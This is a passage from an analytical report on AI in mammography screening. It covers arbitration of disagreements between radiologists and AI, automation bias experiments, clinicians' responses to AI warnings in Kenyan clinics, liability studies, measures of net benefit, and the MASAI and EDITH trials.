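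Researchers running simulations on old mammograms have to assume how an arbitrator would have judged the AI's flags. Sharma and colleagues and Elhakim and colleagues each used a single assumption, but Marinovich, Lotter and colleagues (2024), in *Simulated arbitration of discordance between radiologists and artificial intelligence interpretation*, varied the arbitrator's accuracy to see how much it affected the results.

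A simulation used 108,970 mammograms from Western Australia. In 20,120 cases (18.5%), an AI and a radiologist disagreed and no arbitrator had reviewed the case. The simulation assigned each of these women a chance of recall based on whether she had a cancer found by screening, an interval cancer or no cancer, and repeated this 1,000 times for each set of assumptions.

A perfect arbitrator would have raised detection only from 6.97 to 7.30 cancers per 1,000 women, or by about 36 cancers in total. For a gain to be reasonably certain, the arbitrator had to recall at least 63% of the women with interval cancers and every woman in the disputed group whose cancer was originally found by screening. If the arbitrator recalled only 80% of that second group, the required share of interval cancers rose to 91%. The same AI, reading the same mammograms, could therefore increase or reduce the number of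 cancers found, depending on the decisions of a hypothetical arbitrator.

If the arbitrator recalled more than 6.5% of the healthy women in dispute, the programme's overall recall rate would exceed its actual 3.38%. Of the women flagged by the AI in whom no cancer was found, the Swedish panels recalled 3.6%, the GEMINI readers 3.3% and the German meetings 16%. The Swedish and GEMINI rates are below the Australian limit of 6.5%, but nobody yet knows whether panels that strict also catch 63% of interval cancers. The comparison is only approximate, because the Australian disagreements also included women whom the humans wanted to recall and the AI did not.

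If a simulation reports a single figure for extra cancers detected, that figure therefore relies on a guess about arbitration that could determine the result. The simulation should at least report how the figure changes with a more lenient and a stricter arbitrator.

### What the arbitrator should see

The Swedish results are a reason to hide from the arbitrator, at least at first, whether a flag came from a person or the AI. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* provides another reason. It surveyed 65 radiologists about software that looks for bleeding in the brain. Half of them trusted the software when it agreed with them, but only two did when it contradicted their first impression. An arbitrator with that attitude would see the label "AI only" as a reason to dismiss a flag.

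The source of a flag is useful information. In Sweden, a flag from the AI and one radiologist was much more likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis than a flag from two radiologists, and a panel that never learned who had raised the flag couldn't take this into account. As a reasonable compromise, the arbitrator could see the marked images, record a provisional decision, and only then learn who flagged the woman and how often such flags lead to a cancer diagnosis. For this to work, human and AI marks would have to look alike.

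A confidence value can also help, but the AI's raw score is a poor one. AuntMinnie reports that two of the cancers that only the AI flagged in ScreenTrustCAD had scores of 73 and 54. An arbitrator could easily read 54 as a 54% chance of cancer, although panels found cancer in about 1% of AI-only flags. The programme should convert the score into the share of similar women who turned out to have cancer after a human reader had passed them. A high value might also justify further imaging when the arbitrator can find nothing wrong. Researchers quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI helps out with spotting interval breast cancers* suggest using a score threshold for such cases, which readers might otherwise dismiss.

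The arbitrator also needs to know where to look. Without a mark, the readers in GEMINI would have had to search the whole mammogram again for something at least two colleagues had not thought worth a recall. But marks can miss the tumour, as they often did in Kelly and colleagues' study, so an arbitrator who dismisses the marked spot should still check the rest of that breast.

It is less clear how much a written reason would add. Prinster and Mahmood (2024), in *AI Explanation Type Affects Physician Diagnostic Performance and Trust in AI*, found that the type of explanation affects how well physicians diagnose and how much they trust the software, but more trust helps only when the AI is right. The GEMINI dismissals suggest that arbitrators most need to know whether the AI has compared the mammogram with earlier ones. If it has not, the display should show the earlier images beside the marked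 area. If the finding is new, the most common reason for dismissing a flag no longer applies, and the case deserves more than the half-minute that most cases received.

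## When people give way to the AI and when they ignore it

An arbitrator reviewing a case that only the AI flagged can recall a healthy woman because the AI's confidence seemed high, or dismiss a cancer because no human reader saw it. Readers who see the AI's marks while they read may also search less carefully where there are no marks.

Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong, and it takes two forms. In an error of commission, the person acts on a wrong flag, for example by recalling a healthy woman they would otherwise have cleared. In an error of omission, the person misses something because the machine didn't flag it. Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in the use of software that supports doctors' decisions, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning.

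A mistake counts as automation bias only if the AI caused it. A reader who misses a cancer that the AI also missed might have missed it anyway, so experiments need to measure what readers decide without the AI.

Following the AI is often reasonable. If the AI is right more often than the reader on a certain kind of case, and the reader can't tell which of them is right this time, the reader does best to follow it, though this will occasionally lead to a mistake. The opposite error is to reject correct advice because a machine gave it. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion. A remedy for one error can easily make the other worse, because a reader who learns to distrust the AI will also reject some of its correct flags.

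### Computer-aided detection

Breast screening has already used computer-aided detection (CAD), older software that marked suspicious spots and left the reader to decide whether each one was a real abnormality. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* explains that readers miss some cancers because they never look closely at the right place, and a mark could draw their attention there. A mark is less help when readers see a cancer but wrongly judge it harmless.

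In an early study, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, CAD raised readers' sensitivity when they looked again at mammograms that had come before interval cancers. The researchers warned that the results might not predict everyday practice, because the test set contained far more cancers than screening does and the readers knew they were being tested.

Computer-aided detection (CAD) came into wide use, but it produced many false marks, and large studies found no gain in accuracy. Experiments had already suggested one reason, which is that wrong prompts can mislead readers. In 2004, Alberdi and colleagues showed that readers caught fewer cancers when the software failed to mark them. Several later studies found that CAD could impair radiologists' performance, according to Imaging Technology News (2023). *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar,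 2024) describes both forms of automation bias, in which people miss more cancers and raise more false alarms when CAD fails. Patterson and Kunar replaced the marks with a message beside the image and found that changing the message affected how many cancers people detected.

The software has improved a great deal since then. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* that general radiologists using a current AI found cancers at a rate close to that of breast specialists. An eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), found that with AI support, radiologists were more accurate and spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast.

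Searching where the AI has marked is efficient when the marks are in the right place, but it leaves less time to find what the AI has missed. A better AI makes fewer mistakes, but people may trust it more and so catch a smaller share of those that remain. The net effect depends on the size of each change.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

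| Radiologists' experience | AI suggestion right | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced readers did better, but even the very experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. These figures compare wrong advice with right advice, so part of the gap may come from right suggestions improving accuracy. A wrong BI-RADS category also doesn't always change whether a woman is recalled.

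In *Automation bias in action*, published in July 2026, Taib, Partridge and colleagues asked ten readers from the English screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to judge 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, the readers judged them again with a real AI, Lunit's software, which marked any area it scored at least 10 out of 100. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 healthy women whose mammograms it wrongly marked.

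| Median reader | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for the 14 cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Specificity for the 14 healthy women the AI marked | 21% | 39% |

The median reader caught about ten of the 14 cancers without the AI, but only five or six with it. Eye tracking suggests that readers searched these mammograms slightly less when they had the AI, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. That change is small compared with the fall in sensitivity, so some readers may have looked at the tumour and been reassured because the AI hadn't marked it.

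The second row is more surprising, because wrong marks seem to have made readers less likely to recall healthy women. The reason may be that a mark with a low score reassures readers more than it alarms them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI's marks scored only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without the AI, but only two did with it.

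The readers may instead have become less willing to recall anyone by the second round. The AI round always came second, and both rows show readers recalling fewer women in it. A general reluctance to recall would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, as happened here. It should also have lowered sensitivity on the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly, so the readers' results on those cancers would help to separate the two explanations. Showing half of the readers the AI's marks in the first round would have separated them better.

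The readers also had little previous experience with AI, according to *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026). With more experience, people might rely on it less as they see its mistakes, or more as they get used to it being right. Hall also quotes an editorial in which Paola Clauser warns that radiologists used to a good AI could overlook a change in its performance after an update. Clauser advises each institution to test its AI regularly on local images.

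But radiologists don't always give way to software. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four second readers read mammograms from 220 women, with marks from a first reader, either an AI or a radiologist. When the first reader was wrong, the odds that the second reader would correct the error were about twice as high if the first reader was the AI. Most of this difference came from second readers rejecting the AI's false positives.

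Telling the second readers that the marks came from an AI raised the share of cases in which they corrected an error from 13.6% to 19.1%. Their scepticism was reasonable, because the AI raised more false alarms than the radiologists did. But they also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked. These second readers had received a one-page summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes, whereas Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists had just watched their supposed AI get ten cases in a row right. This difference could explain much of the contrast between the two groups.

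With human and AI first readers combined, the second readers corrected 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) but only 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%). A second reader has a mark to examine when checking a false alarm, but has to find a missed cancer without one.

### Why deference does more harm with two readers

*Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* (Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues, 2024) simulated five ways of using AI in the screening programme of Victoria, Australia. Two of them, using the AI as the second reader and letting it decide the cases it was most confident about, improved sensitivity by 1.9–2.5% and specificity by up to 0.6%, while removing 48–80.7% of human readings. Automation bias worsened the results in designs with several readers but improved them for a single reader.

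In the earlier example of 100,000 women, the human's and the AI's errors were independent. Suppose the human now sees the AI's answer first and adopts it in a quarter of the cases where they would have disagreed, regardless of which one is right.

| | Human uninfluenced | Human gives way in a quarter of disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Human decides alone: cancers recalled | 600 | 610 |
| Human decides alone: false recalls | 3,968 | 4,216 |
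| Human and AI, with arbitration: cancers recalled | 704 | 688 |
| Human and AI, with arbitration: false recalls | 2,758 | 3,308 |
| Human and AI disagree | 8.8% | 6.6% |

A human who decides alone finds ten more cancers but makes 248 more false recalls. That is a net benefit if finding a cancer is worth 50 times as much as avoiding a false recall, as the flagging rule assumed. With two readers and an arbitrator, the same habit misses 16 more cancers and adds about 550 false recalls.

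The harm comes from cases that no longer reach the arbitrator. The human withdraws their flags on 30 cancers that the AI missed, and the arbitrator would have upheld 24 of those flags. The human also agrees to recall 1,190 healthy women whom only the AI had flagged, and they go straight to the clinic. Agreeing with the AI's correct flags catches only eight more cancers, because the arbitrator would have upheld most of those flags anyway.

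Meanwhile, the disagreement rate falls from 8.8% to 6.6%, which a manager might take as a sign that the software and staff were working better together. To avoid the problem, a programme that uses an AI as its second reader should hide the AI's result from the first reader until they have recorded a decision.

### How the rate of flags changes the response

People learn to dismiss an AI's flags if it often raises false alarms. If it seldom flags anything, each flag may get more attention, but people can come to trust that a case is normal when the AI doesn't flag it. Both habits form easily in screening because cancer is so rare.

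A reader who judges 5,000 mammograms a year and can see the results of the AI in the example would see it flag about 280 women, of whom 32 have cancer and 248 don't. It would pass the other 4,720, of whom only eight have cancer. The clinic soon finds out which flags were false, but cancers that both the reader and the AI miss can take years to surface. The reader's daily experience is therefore that most flags are wrong and that the AI is almost always right when it passes a mammogram. Both are true on average, but neither is enough to decide what to do with a particular mammogram.

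Raising the threshold at which the AI flags a mammogram makes each flag more credible but leaves more cancers unflagged. AuntMinnie reports that Taib and colleagues want manufacturers to set thresholds that reduce missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false marks, but they also want to avoid adding marks. Readers took 34 seconds over mammograms with four or more marks and 25 seconds over those with none. Lowering the threshold of any given AI can only add marks, so meeting both aims would require a more accurate AI.

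### Warnings in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has measured how clinicians respond to AI warnings in everyday work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes its tool, AI Consult, which uses a language model to check clinicians' notes during a visit. A green tick means the model found no concerns, and a yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the clinician may open or ignore. A red warning is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Unlike an AI that reads the mammogram itself, this model relies on the clinician's notes, so it can't respond to a symptom that nobody wrote down.

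Penda had to raise the threshold for red warnings because, in early tests, too many of them concerned gaps in the patient's history. The requests for more history were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed the clinics' work too much. Because of a design fault, acknowledging one warning could also trigger another check before the clinician had finished typing, which led to a string of pop-ups. The developers found that clinicians might begin to ignore warnings if the threshold was too low.

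Penda randomly chose about half of its clinicians to see the warnings, while the tool ran silently for the rest. The comparison covered 39,849 visits. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved, so showing the warnings made almost no difference. Penda then made the tool faster, coached the clinicians and showed them how their rates compared with their colleagues'. The unresolved share fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the warnings and stayed at 40% among those who did not.

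Physicians then judged a sample of the notes without knowing which group each visit belonged to. In the main study period, clinicians who saw the warnings made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors had been only 4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have depended on persuading clinicians to act on the warnings, though Penda was also improving the tool during that month. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

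The colour of the final warning was a useful but imperfect guide to the quality of care:

| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

(The colours are for diagnosis and treatment separately, and include visits in which the clinician never saw them.)

Reviewers found errors in a fifth of the diagnoses that the tool had approved with a green tick, so a clinician who trusted every tick would have missed many errors. But they found no diagnostic error in more than half of the visits that ended with a red warning about the diagnosis, so leaving a warning unresolved was not always a mistake. These rates are rough because the reviewers agreed only modestly about what counted as an error.

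In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues describe a later randomised trial that tested the tool without extra incentives to use it. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated the advice in 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. Since only 82 warnings were rated lower, at least 723 of the 805 that clinicians did not fully follow contained sound advice. The experts judged 716 of the 1,000 decisions about whether to follow the advice to be unjustified.

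Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of other patients. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool but was also compatible with no benefit. The lack of a clear benefit may be partly because clinicians ignored the tool's advice, but treatment failures were also too rare for the trial to detect a modest improvement.

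Experts rated only 42 of the 1,000 warnings unsafe or inappropriate to any degree, so clinicians in these clinics ignored good advice much more often than they could have followed bad advice. Although a screening panel can be right to dismiss nearly all flags raised only by the AI, a clinician who dismissed nearly all of Penda's red warnings would usually be making a mistake.

### Fear of being sued

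A radiologist who overrules the AI leaves a record that could count against them in court. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. In one of the two cases, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Nearly 75% of the jurors sided with the patient when the AI had found the bleeding, compared with just over 56% when the case didn't mention AI and 50% when the AI had missed the bleeding too.

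Jurors were more lenient when they were told how accurate the AI was. In the version where the AI had also missed the bleeding, half of jurors sided with the patient, compared with a third of those who were told how often the AI's negative results were wrong. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suggests that people tend to assume AI gets everything right, and sympathise more with radiologists who contradict it once they know it makes mistakes.

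The order of work also mattered. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who had overruled a correct AI. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's flag already in view, nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. When the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the flag, 53% thought so. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer but probably reduces liability. Double reading already includes the reading before the flag if the human doesn't see the AI's result until afterwards.

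The experiments used short, invented cases about emergency scans and didn't measure whether radiologists change their decisions for fear of a lawsuit. But such a fear would push arbitrators towards recalling women they think are healthy. In the earlier flagging example, the arbitrator wrongly upheld 30% of the flags for healthy women, and a flag was worth raising if the chance of cancer was above 1.0%. If fear doubled that 30% to 60%, the threshold would rise to 1.7%. If the arbitrator also upheld 90% of correct flags instead of 80%, the threshold would still rise to about 1.5%. An AI should therefore flag fewer women when it works with an arbitrator who fears being sued.

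If a dismissed AI-only flag led to a lawsuit, the most relevant figure for a jury would be how often women with such flags turn out to have cancer, which was about one in a hundred for the Swedish and Scottish panels. Citing the AI's overall accuracy instead would make the dismissal look much less reasonable, because that figure includes the obvious cancers that human readers also catch.

### What reduces automation bias

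Making people decide before they see the AI's answer does not always stop them from giving way to it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a test of this by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category without telling them. When the radiologists saw the AI's answer first, they followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they gave their own answer first, they abandoned a correct answer for the wrong one in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

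Deciding first made little difference because the radiologists could still change their minds, as language models did when researchers asked them to reconsider. The radiologist's first answer has to stand, as an AI checker's does. A programme should also keep a record of an arbitrator's provisional decision, and ask for a reason if the arbitrator changes it after learning who raised the flag.

Pesapane and colleagues also tried showing heatmaps, coloured overlays of the areas that most influenced the AI. These roughly halved both error rates, to 17.8% and 17.2%. The least experienced radiologists benefited most, with the first rate falling from 41.7% to 20.0%. But the heatmaps always came in the last round, after the radiologists had read the same mammograms twice. They also probably reflected the AI's original reading, so they could have clashed with the altered recommendation and hinted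 to readers that something was wrong. When an AI makes its own mistake, its heatmap may support it.

A third possibility is to tell readers when the AI is unsure. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes work that Manisha Bahl and colleagues presented in December 2026. The AI sorts its results into three zones: reliably positive, reliably negative and uncertain. Radiologists should rely on their own judgement in the uncertain zone. Sensitivity was 61.7% without AI, 73.3% with ordinary AI and 93% or 95% with the three zones (Hall gives both figures). Specificity did not clearly change.

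This is the most promising of the three results because it directly addresses readers' trust in the AI when it marks nothing. An ordinary AI shows no mark both when it is confident that a breast is healthy and when its score is merely below the threshold, and the zones separate these two cases. However, the test was very different from screening. About a third of the women whom unaided readers cleared had cancer, so the researchers must have used a set with a very high share of cancers. The zones also can't help when the AI is confidently wrong, and Bahl says larger studies are needed.

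Penda's results suggest that feedback can change habits. Among clinicians who saw the warnings, the share of visits in which the first check produced a red warning fell from 45% to 35% during the study, while it stayed at 45–50% among clinicians who didn't see them. Those who saw the warnings seem to have learned to avoid problems before the tool flagged them. But this feedback came from the AI, not from patients' outcomes, so clinicians could have learned its mistakes along with its good advice.

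Screening programmes can tell readers how their cases turned out, though feedback on missed cancers comes slowly. They could speed it up by collecting old mammograms in which the AI missed a tumour and mixing them into readers' training. Pesapane and colleagues similarly recommend training on common AI failures and on disagreements between people and AI. Such training should also include correct AI flags that radiologists dismissed, or readers will learn only to distrust the software.

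Dratsch, quoted by RSNA, adds that people show less automation bias when they feel accountable for their own decisions. The mock jurors' judgements suggest that the kind of accountability matters. If radiologists expect blame mainly for overruling an AI that turns out to be right, they are safest agreeing with it. To encourage independent judgement, a programme would have to review wrongly accepted flags as carefully as wrongly dismissed ones.

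## How to measure what the disagreements are worth

To review its flags properly, a programme has to know which were right, and it can't learn that from an agreement rate. For example, in the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI read mammograms from the same 54,991 women. We can use the trial's counts to estimate how another radiologist and the AI would each have done as the second reader beside one radiologist. This assumes that the two radiologists were interchangeable, so each raised half of the flags that only one of them raised.

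| Second reader | Disagreements with the first | Recalls added | Cancers found among them | Recalls opposed | Cancers found among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 2,490 (4.5%) | 1,245 | 35 | 1,245 | 35 |
| AI | 3,760 (6.8%) | 2,202 | about 50 | 1,558 | about 14 |

Compared with the radiologist, the AI would have pointed out more of the cancers that the first reader missed and opposed fewer correct recalls. Judging by agreement alone would still favour the radiologist, because the AI disagreed with the first reader 50% more often. These figures are rough because the Swedish panels knew all three opinions when they decided. The figures also leave out any cancers in women the panels decided not to recall.

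### Counting benefits and harms

GEMINI, the Scottish study in which senior readers reviewed the AI's extra flags, provides the data for better measures. The readers reviewed 1,345 AI-only flags, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, which is 8.2 added cancers per 1,000 reviews. The other 44 recalls were false alarms, or four for every added cancer.

A programme also has to subtract the cancers lost when the AI wrongly opposes a recall and the arbitrator sides with it. Net benefit combines all of this:

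net benefit = B × (cancers added − cancers lost) − F × (false recalls added − false recalls avoided) − R × reviews

As in the flagging rule, B is the value of finding a cancer, F is the harm of a false recall and R is the cost of a review. With the same illustrative values of 500 for B, 10 for F and 1 for R, GEMINI's flags have a net benefit of 11 × 500 − 44 × 10 − 1,345 × 1, or 3,715.

Since B is so hard to settle, it is often more useful to ask how large it must be for the flags to be worthwhile. In GEMINI, each added cancer took 122 reviews and four false recalls, which together cost 162 units. The flags therefore break even if finding a cancer is worth 162 reviews. The last column of this table gives the same figure for other studies:

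| Source | Flags | Who had passed the woman | Reviews per cancer | Cancers per 1,000 reviews | False recalls per cancer | Break-even value of a cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martiniussen and colleagues (Norway) | One of two radiologists | One radiologist | 51 | 19 | 11.6 | 168 |
| de Vries and colleagues (GEMINI) | AI only | Two readers, plus an arbitrator if they differed | 122 | 8 | 4.0 | 162 |
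| de Vries and colleagues, stricter operating point | AI only | The same | 90 | 11 | 3.5 | 125 |
| Diagnostic Imaging (ScreenTrustCAD) | AI only | Two radiologists | 99 | 10 | 3.5 | 135 |
| Diagnostic Imaging (ScreenTrustCAD) | One radiologist only | One radiologist and the AI | 206 | 5 | 28.2 | 489 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | AI only | Two radiologists | 86 | 12 | 13.9 | 225 |
| Eisemann and colleagues (PRAIM) | AI warnings | One radiologist | 11 | 91 | 1.7 | 27 |

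Norway's disagreements look more than twice as productive as GEMINI's flags when only reviews are counted. Counting false recalls as well makes the two almost level, because Norway's meetings recalled nearly 12 healthy women for each cancer and GEMINI's readers recalled four. GEMINI does better if a false recall is considered worse than about nine reviews, and otherwise Norway does.

The 449 flags that GEMINI's stricter operating point would have dropped led to nine false recalls and one detected cancer, so they break even only if finding a cancer is worth 539 reviews. But that estimate depends on one woman's cancer. The total of 11 cancers is also small, and is compatible with a long-run yield from about one in 70 to one in 245. De Vries and colleagues repeated their main tests with nine extra cancers instead of 11 and reached the same conclusions.

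None of the rows subtracts lost cancers, because the AI in these studies could only add flags. The loss can be considerable when the AI replaces a reader. In the English simulation by Kelly and colleagues, the AI added 231 cancer detections and lost 40, so reporting only the gains would have overstated the net effect by about a fifth.

One design simulated in GEMINI replaced the second reader with the AI whenever the AI and the first reader both cleared a woman, so women whom only the second reader would have flagged were not recalled. De Vries and colleagues report that this cut recalls by 12.2%, or about 60 women, and still found every cancer that routine reading had found. But the absence of cancers among those 60 women might be luck, even if the true rate for such recalls were 3.4%, as it was for Swedish recalls prompted by only one radiologist.

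### Why GEMINI and Norway are not equivalent

In GEMINI, the AI's flags counted only after two people had read the mammogram and an arbitrator had settled any dispute. Routine screening had found 106 cancers by then, so the AI could add only those it had missed. In Norway, by contrast, a disagreement meant that only one radiologist had cleared the woman.

In the Swedish counts, the AI's flags led to one cancer for every 99 women flagged after two radiologists had passed them. Alongside a single radiologist, as in the first table, the same AI would have added one cancer for every 44 flags, close to the one in 36 for a second radiologist. This suggests that most of the AI's apparent disadvantage in reviews per cancer comes from reading after two radiologists instead of alongside one.

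In Norway, either radiologist could have raised the flag, so the second may not have added all 697 cancers. If the second radiologist raised half of the flags, and those were as likely as the first radiologist's to turn out to be cancer, the second added about 349 of the 697. Those flags would also have led to half of the reviews, so the yield would still be one in 51.

The women screened and the review process also differed between GEMINI and Norway. Scottish women wait three years between screens and Norwegian women two, and routine screening found 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women in GEMINI against 6.2 in Norway. A flag is more likely to be right when more cancers are present. Most of GEMINI's reviews took less than half a minute but needed two or three senior people. At a Norwegian meeting, two radiologists discuss the case and consult a third if they can't agree. Because reviews vary this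 much, a programme should use the hours its own staff spend instead of the more convenient count of reviews.

### Outcomes that stay hidden

Clinics test only the women a programme recalls. If both readers pass a woman, or an arbitrator dismisses a flag on her scan, she has no biopsy and nobody learns whether she had cancer. The number of cancers found among flagged women is therefore a minimum.

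GEMINI's readers dismissed the AI's flags on 1,290 women. If these women develop cancer as often as the women whose disagreements Norwegian meetings dismissed, about 16 will be diagnosed within two years. If all 16 tumours were visible where the AI had marked them, the AI would have been right about 27 women, or one in 50, including these 16, and the readers would have wrongly dismissed more than half of the 27. If none were visible, the readers dismissed no one they should have recalled. The published results are consistent with both possibilities.

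Follow-up fills part of the gap. Martiniussen and colleagues tracked Norwegian women until their next screen two years later:

| Result at the first of the two screens | Women | Interval cancers | Cancers found at the next screen | Later cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both radiologists passed her | 437,096 | 735 | 1,650 | 5.5 |
| The meeting dismissed her case | 30,242 | 117 | 277 | 13.0 |
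| The clinic found no cancer | 16,756 | 59 | 89 | 8.8 |

(The rates are slightly too low, because some women did not return for the next screen.)

The higher rate after a dismissal suggests that the flags carried some information, even if most of them were rightly rejected at the meetings. But four in five of the later cancers were in women the radiologists had agreed about, and following up only the disagreements would leave those cancers uncounted.

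An interval cancer usually grew large enough for someone to notice, so finding it earlier might well have helped. The benefit is less clear for a cancer found at the next screen, which may have been present two years before but growing too slowly to do harm, or may not have existed yet. In Norway, the next-round cancers that followed a dismissal were much like those in women whom both radiologists had passed, with median diameters of 14 mm and 13 mm and spread to the lymph nodes in 19.6% and 18.6%. If the dismissals delayed these diagnoses, the delay did not obviously make the tumours worse than other women's.

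Neither count shows whether a tumour was visible earlier, so reviewers still have to go back to the original images. Follow-up also can't show whether a particular patient's cancer was overdiagnosed, because once surgeons remove a tumour, nobody can observe what it would have done.

However, comparing two groups can reveal overdiagnosis. If a checker finds 100 extra cancers early, its group should have up to 100 fewer cancers later than the other group. If the later total is only 40 lower, the other 60 would not have surfaced during the follow-up, either because they were growing slowly or would never have caused trouble. The two groups must be alike at the start, and assigning women at random is the most reliable way to ensure that.

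### The MASAI trial

Sweden's MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was the first trial to do this on a large scale. Its researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women at four centres to AI-supported reading or to ordinary double reading. In the AI group, software called Transpara first scored each mammogram's risk, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two read it. The software also supported the radiologists as they read.

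Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% with two unaided radiologists, according to the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026). Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that, in earlier analyses, screening with AI detected 29% more cancers, produced no more false positives, and reduced radiologists' reading by 44%.

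The ecancer article overstates the result by crediting the AI with the 12% reduction. At Norway's rate of 1.9 interval cancers per 1,000 women, each half of the trial would have about 100, and chance alone typically makes two such counts differ by about 14. A 12% reduction is compatible with a true effect anywhere from about a third fewer interval cancers to a sixth more. MASAI is good evidence that screening can drop many second readings without causing a large rise in interval cancers, but much weaker evidence that AI reduces them.

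The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because every extra cancer found at screening raises it, including any that would never have caused harm. For every 100 cancers the two radiologists found at screening, about another 35 surfaced between screens (interval cancers). With AI, the figures were about 129 and 31. Even if interval cancers had not fallen, sensitivity would have risen to about 78%, a rise that accounts for more than two-thirds of the improvement.

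For 29 extra cancers found at screening, there were only about four fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 25 would probably have been found at the next screen, about two years later. Others may have been overdiagnosed. The next round could help to distinguish the two, since early detection should leave fewer cancers to find in the AI group. But the trial has so far evaluated only one round, as Wendie Berg, a breast radiologist, points out in an interview with Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*. She also notes that four centres in one country may not represent screening elsewhere.

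The MASAI trial can't show what disagreements between radiologists and AI are worth, because it changed two things at once. It kept double reading only for the women at highest risk, and it gave radiologists the AI's help. A radiologist might have found a tumour because the software pointed it out, without first recording an opinion for the software to contradict. A trial that measured disagreements would need to record the radiologist's opinion before revealing the AI's.

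### The EDITH trial

One arm of a new British trial has this order. EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) began recruiting in Cambridge in November 2026. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), its entry in a register of clinical studies, gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres. Each centre will use all three ways of reading, and chance will decide which one applies on a given clinic day:

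| Arm | Who reads the mammogram | What goes to arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Two human experts | Disagreements |
| AI as second reader | One human expert, then the AI | Disagreements |
| AI as triage | The AI, then one expert if the risk is low or two if it is high | Disagreements, and every case with a very high AI score |

In the triage arm, the experts will know the AI's result as they read, much as in MASAI.

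The two main outcomes are the cancer detection rate and the recall rate. The investigators would consider detecting one extra cancer per 1,000 women a meaningful gain, and they will tolerate up to two extra recalls per 1,000, a limit they set after consulting members of the public. GEMINI's extra reviews alone would have exceeded this limit, adding about five recalls per 1,000 women. EDITH's second-reader arm has a better chance of staying within it, because it also removes the recalls that a second human would have added.

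Both targets are harder to meet than they look. The trial has to show that the true increase in recalls is below two per 1,000. With about 220,000 women in each arm, chance could shift the estimate by nearly one per 1,000, so the observed increase would have to be about one or less. For detection, the register describes the null hypothesis as a difference smaller than one cancer per 1,000. Taken literally, this means a true gain of exactly one would not be enough, and the trial would have to observe a gain of about 1.6. To pass both tests, an AI would have to replace false recalls with correct ones.

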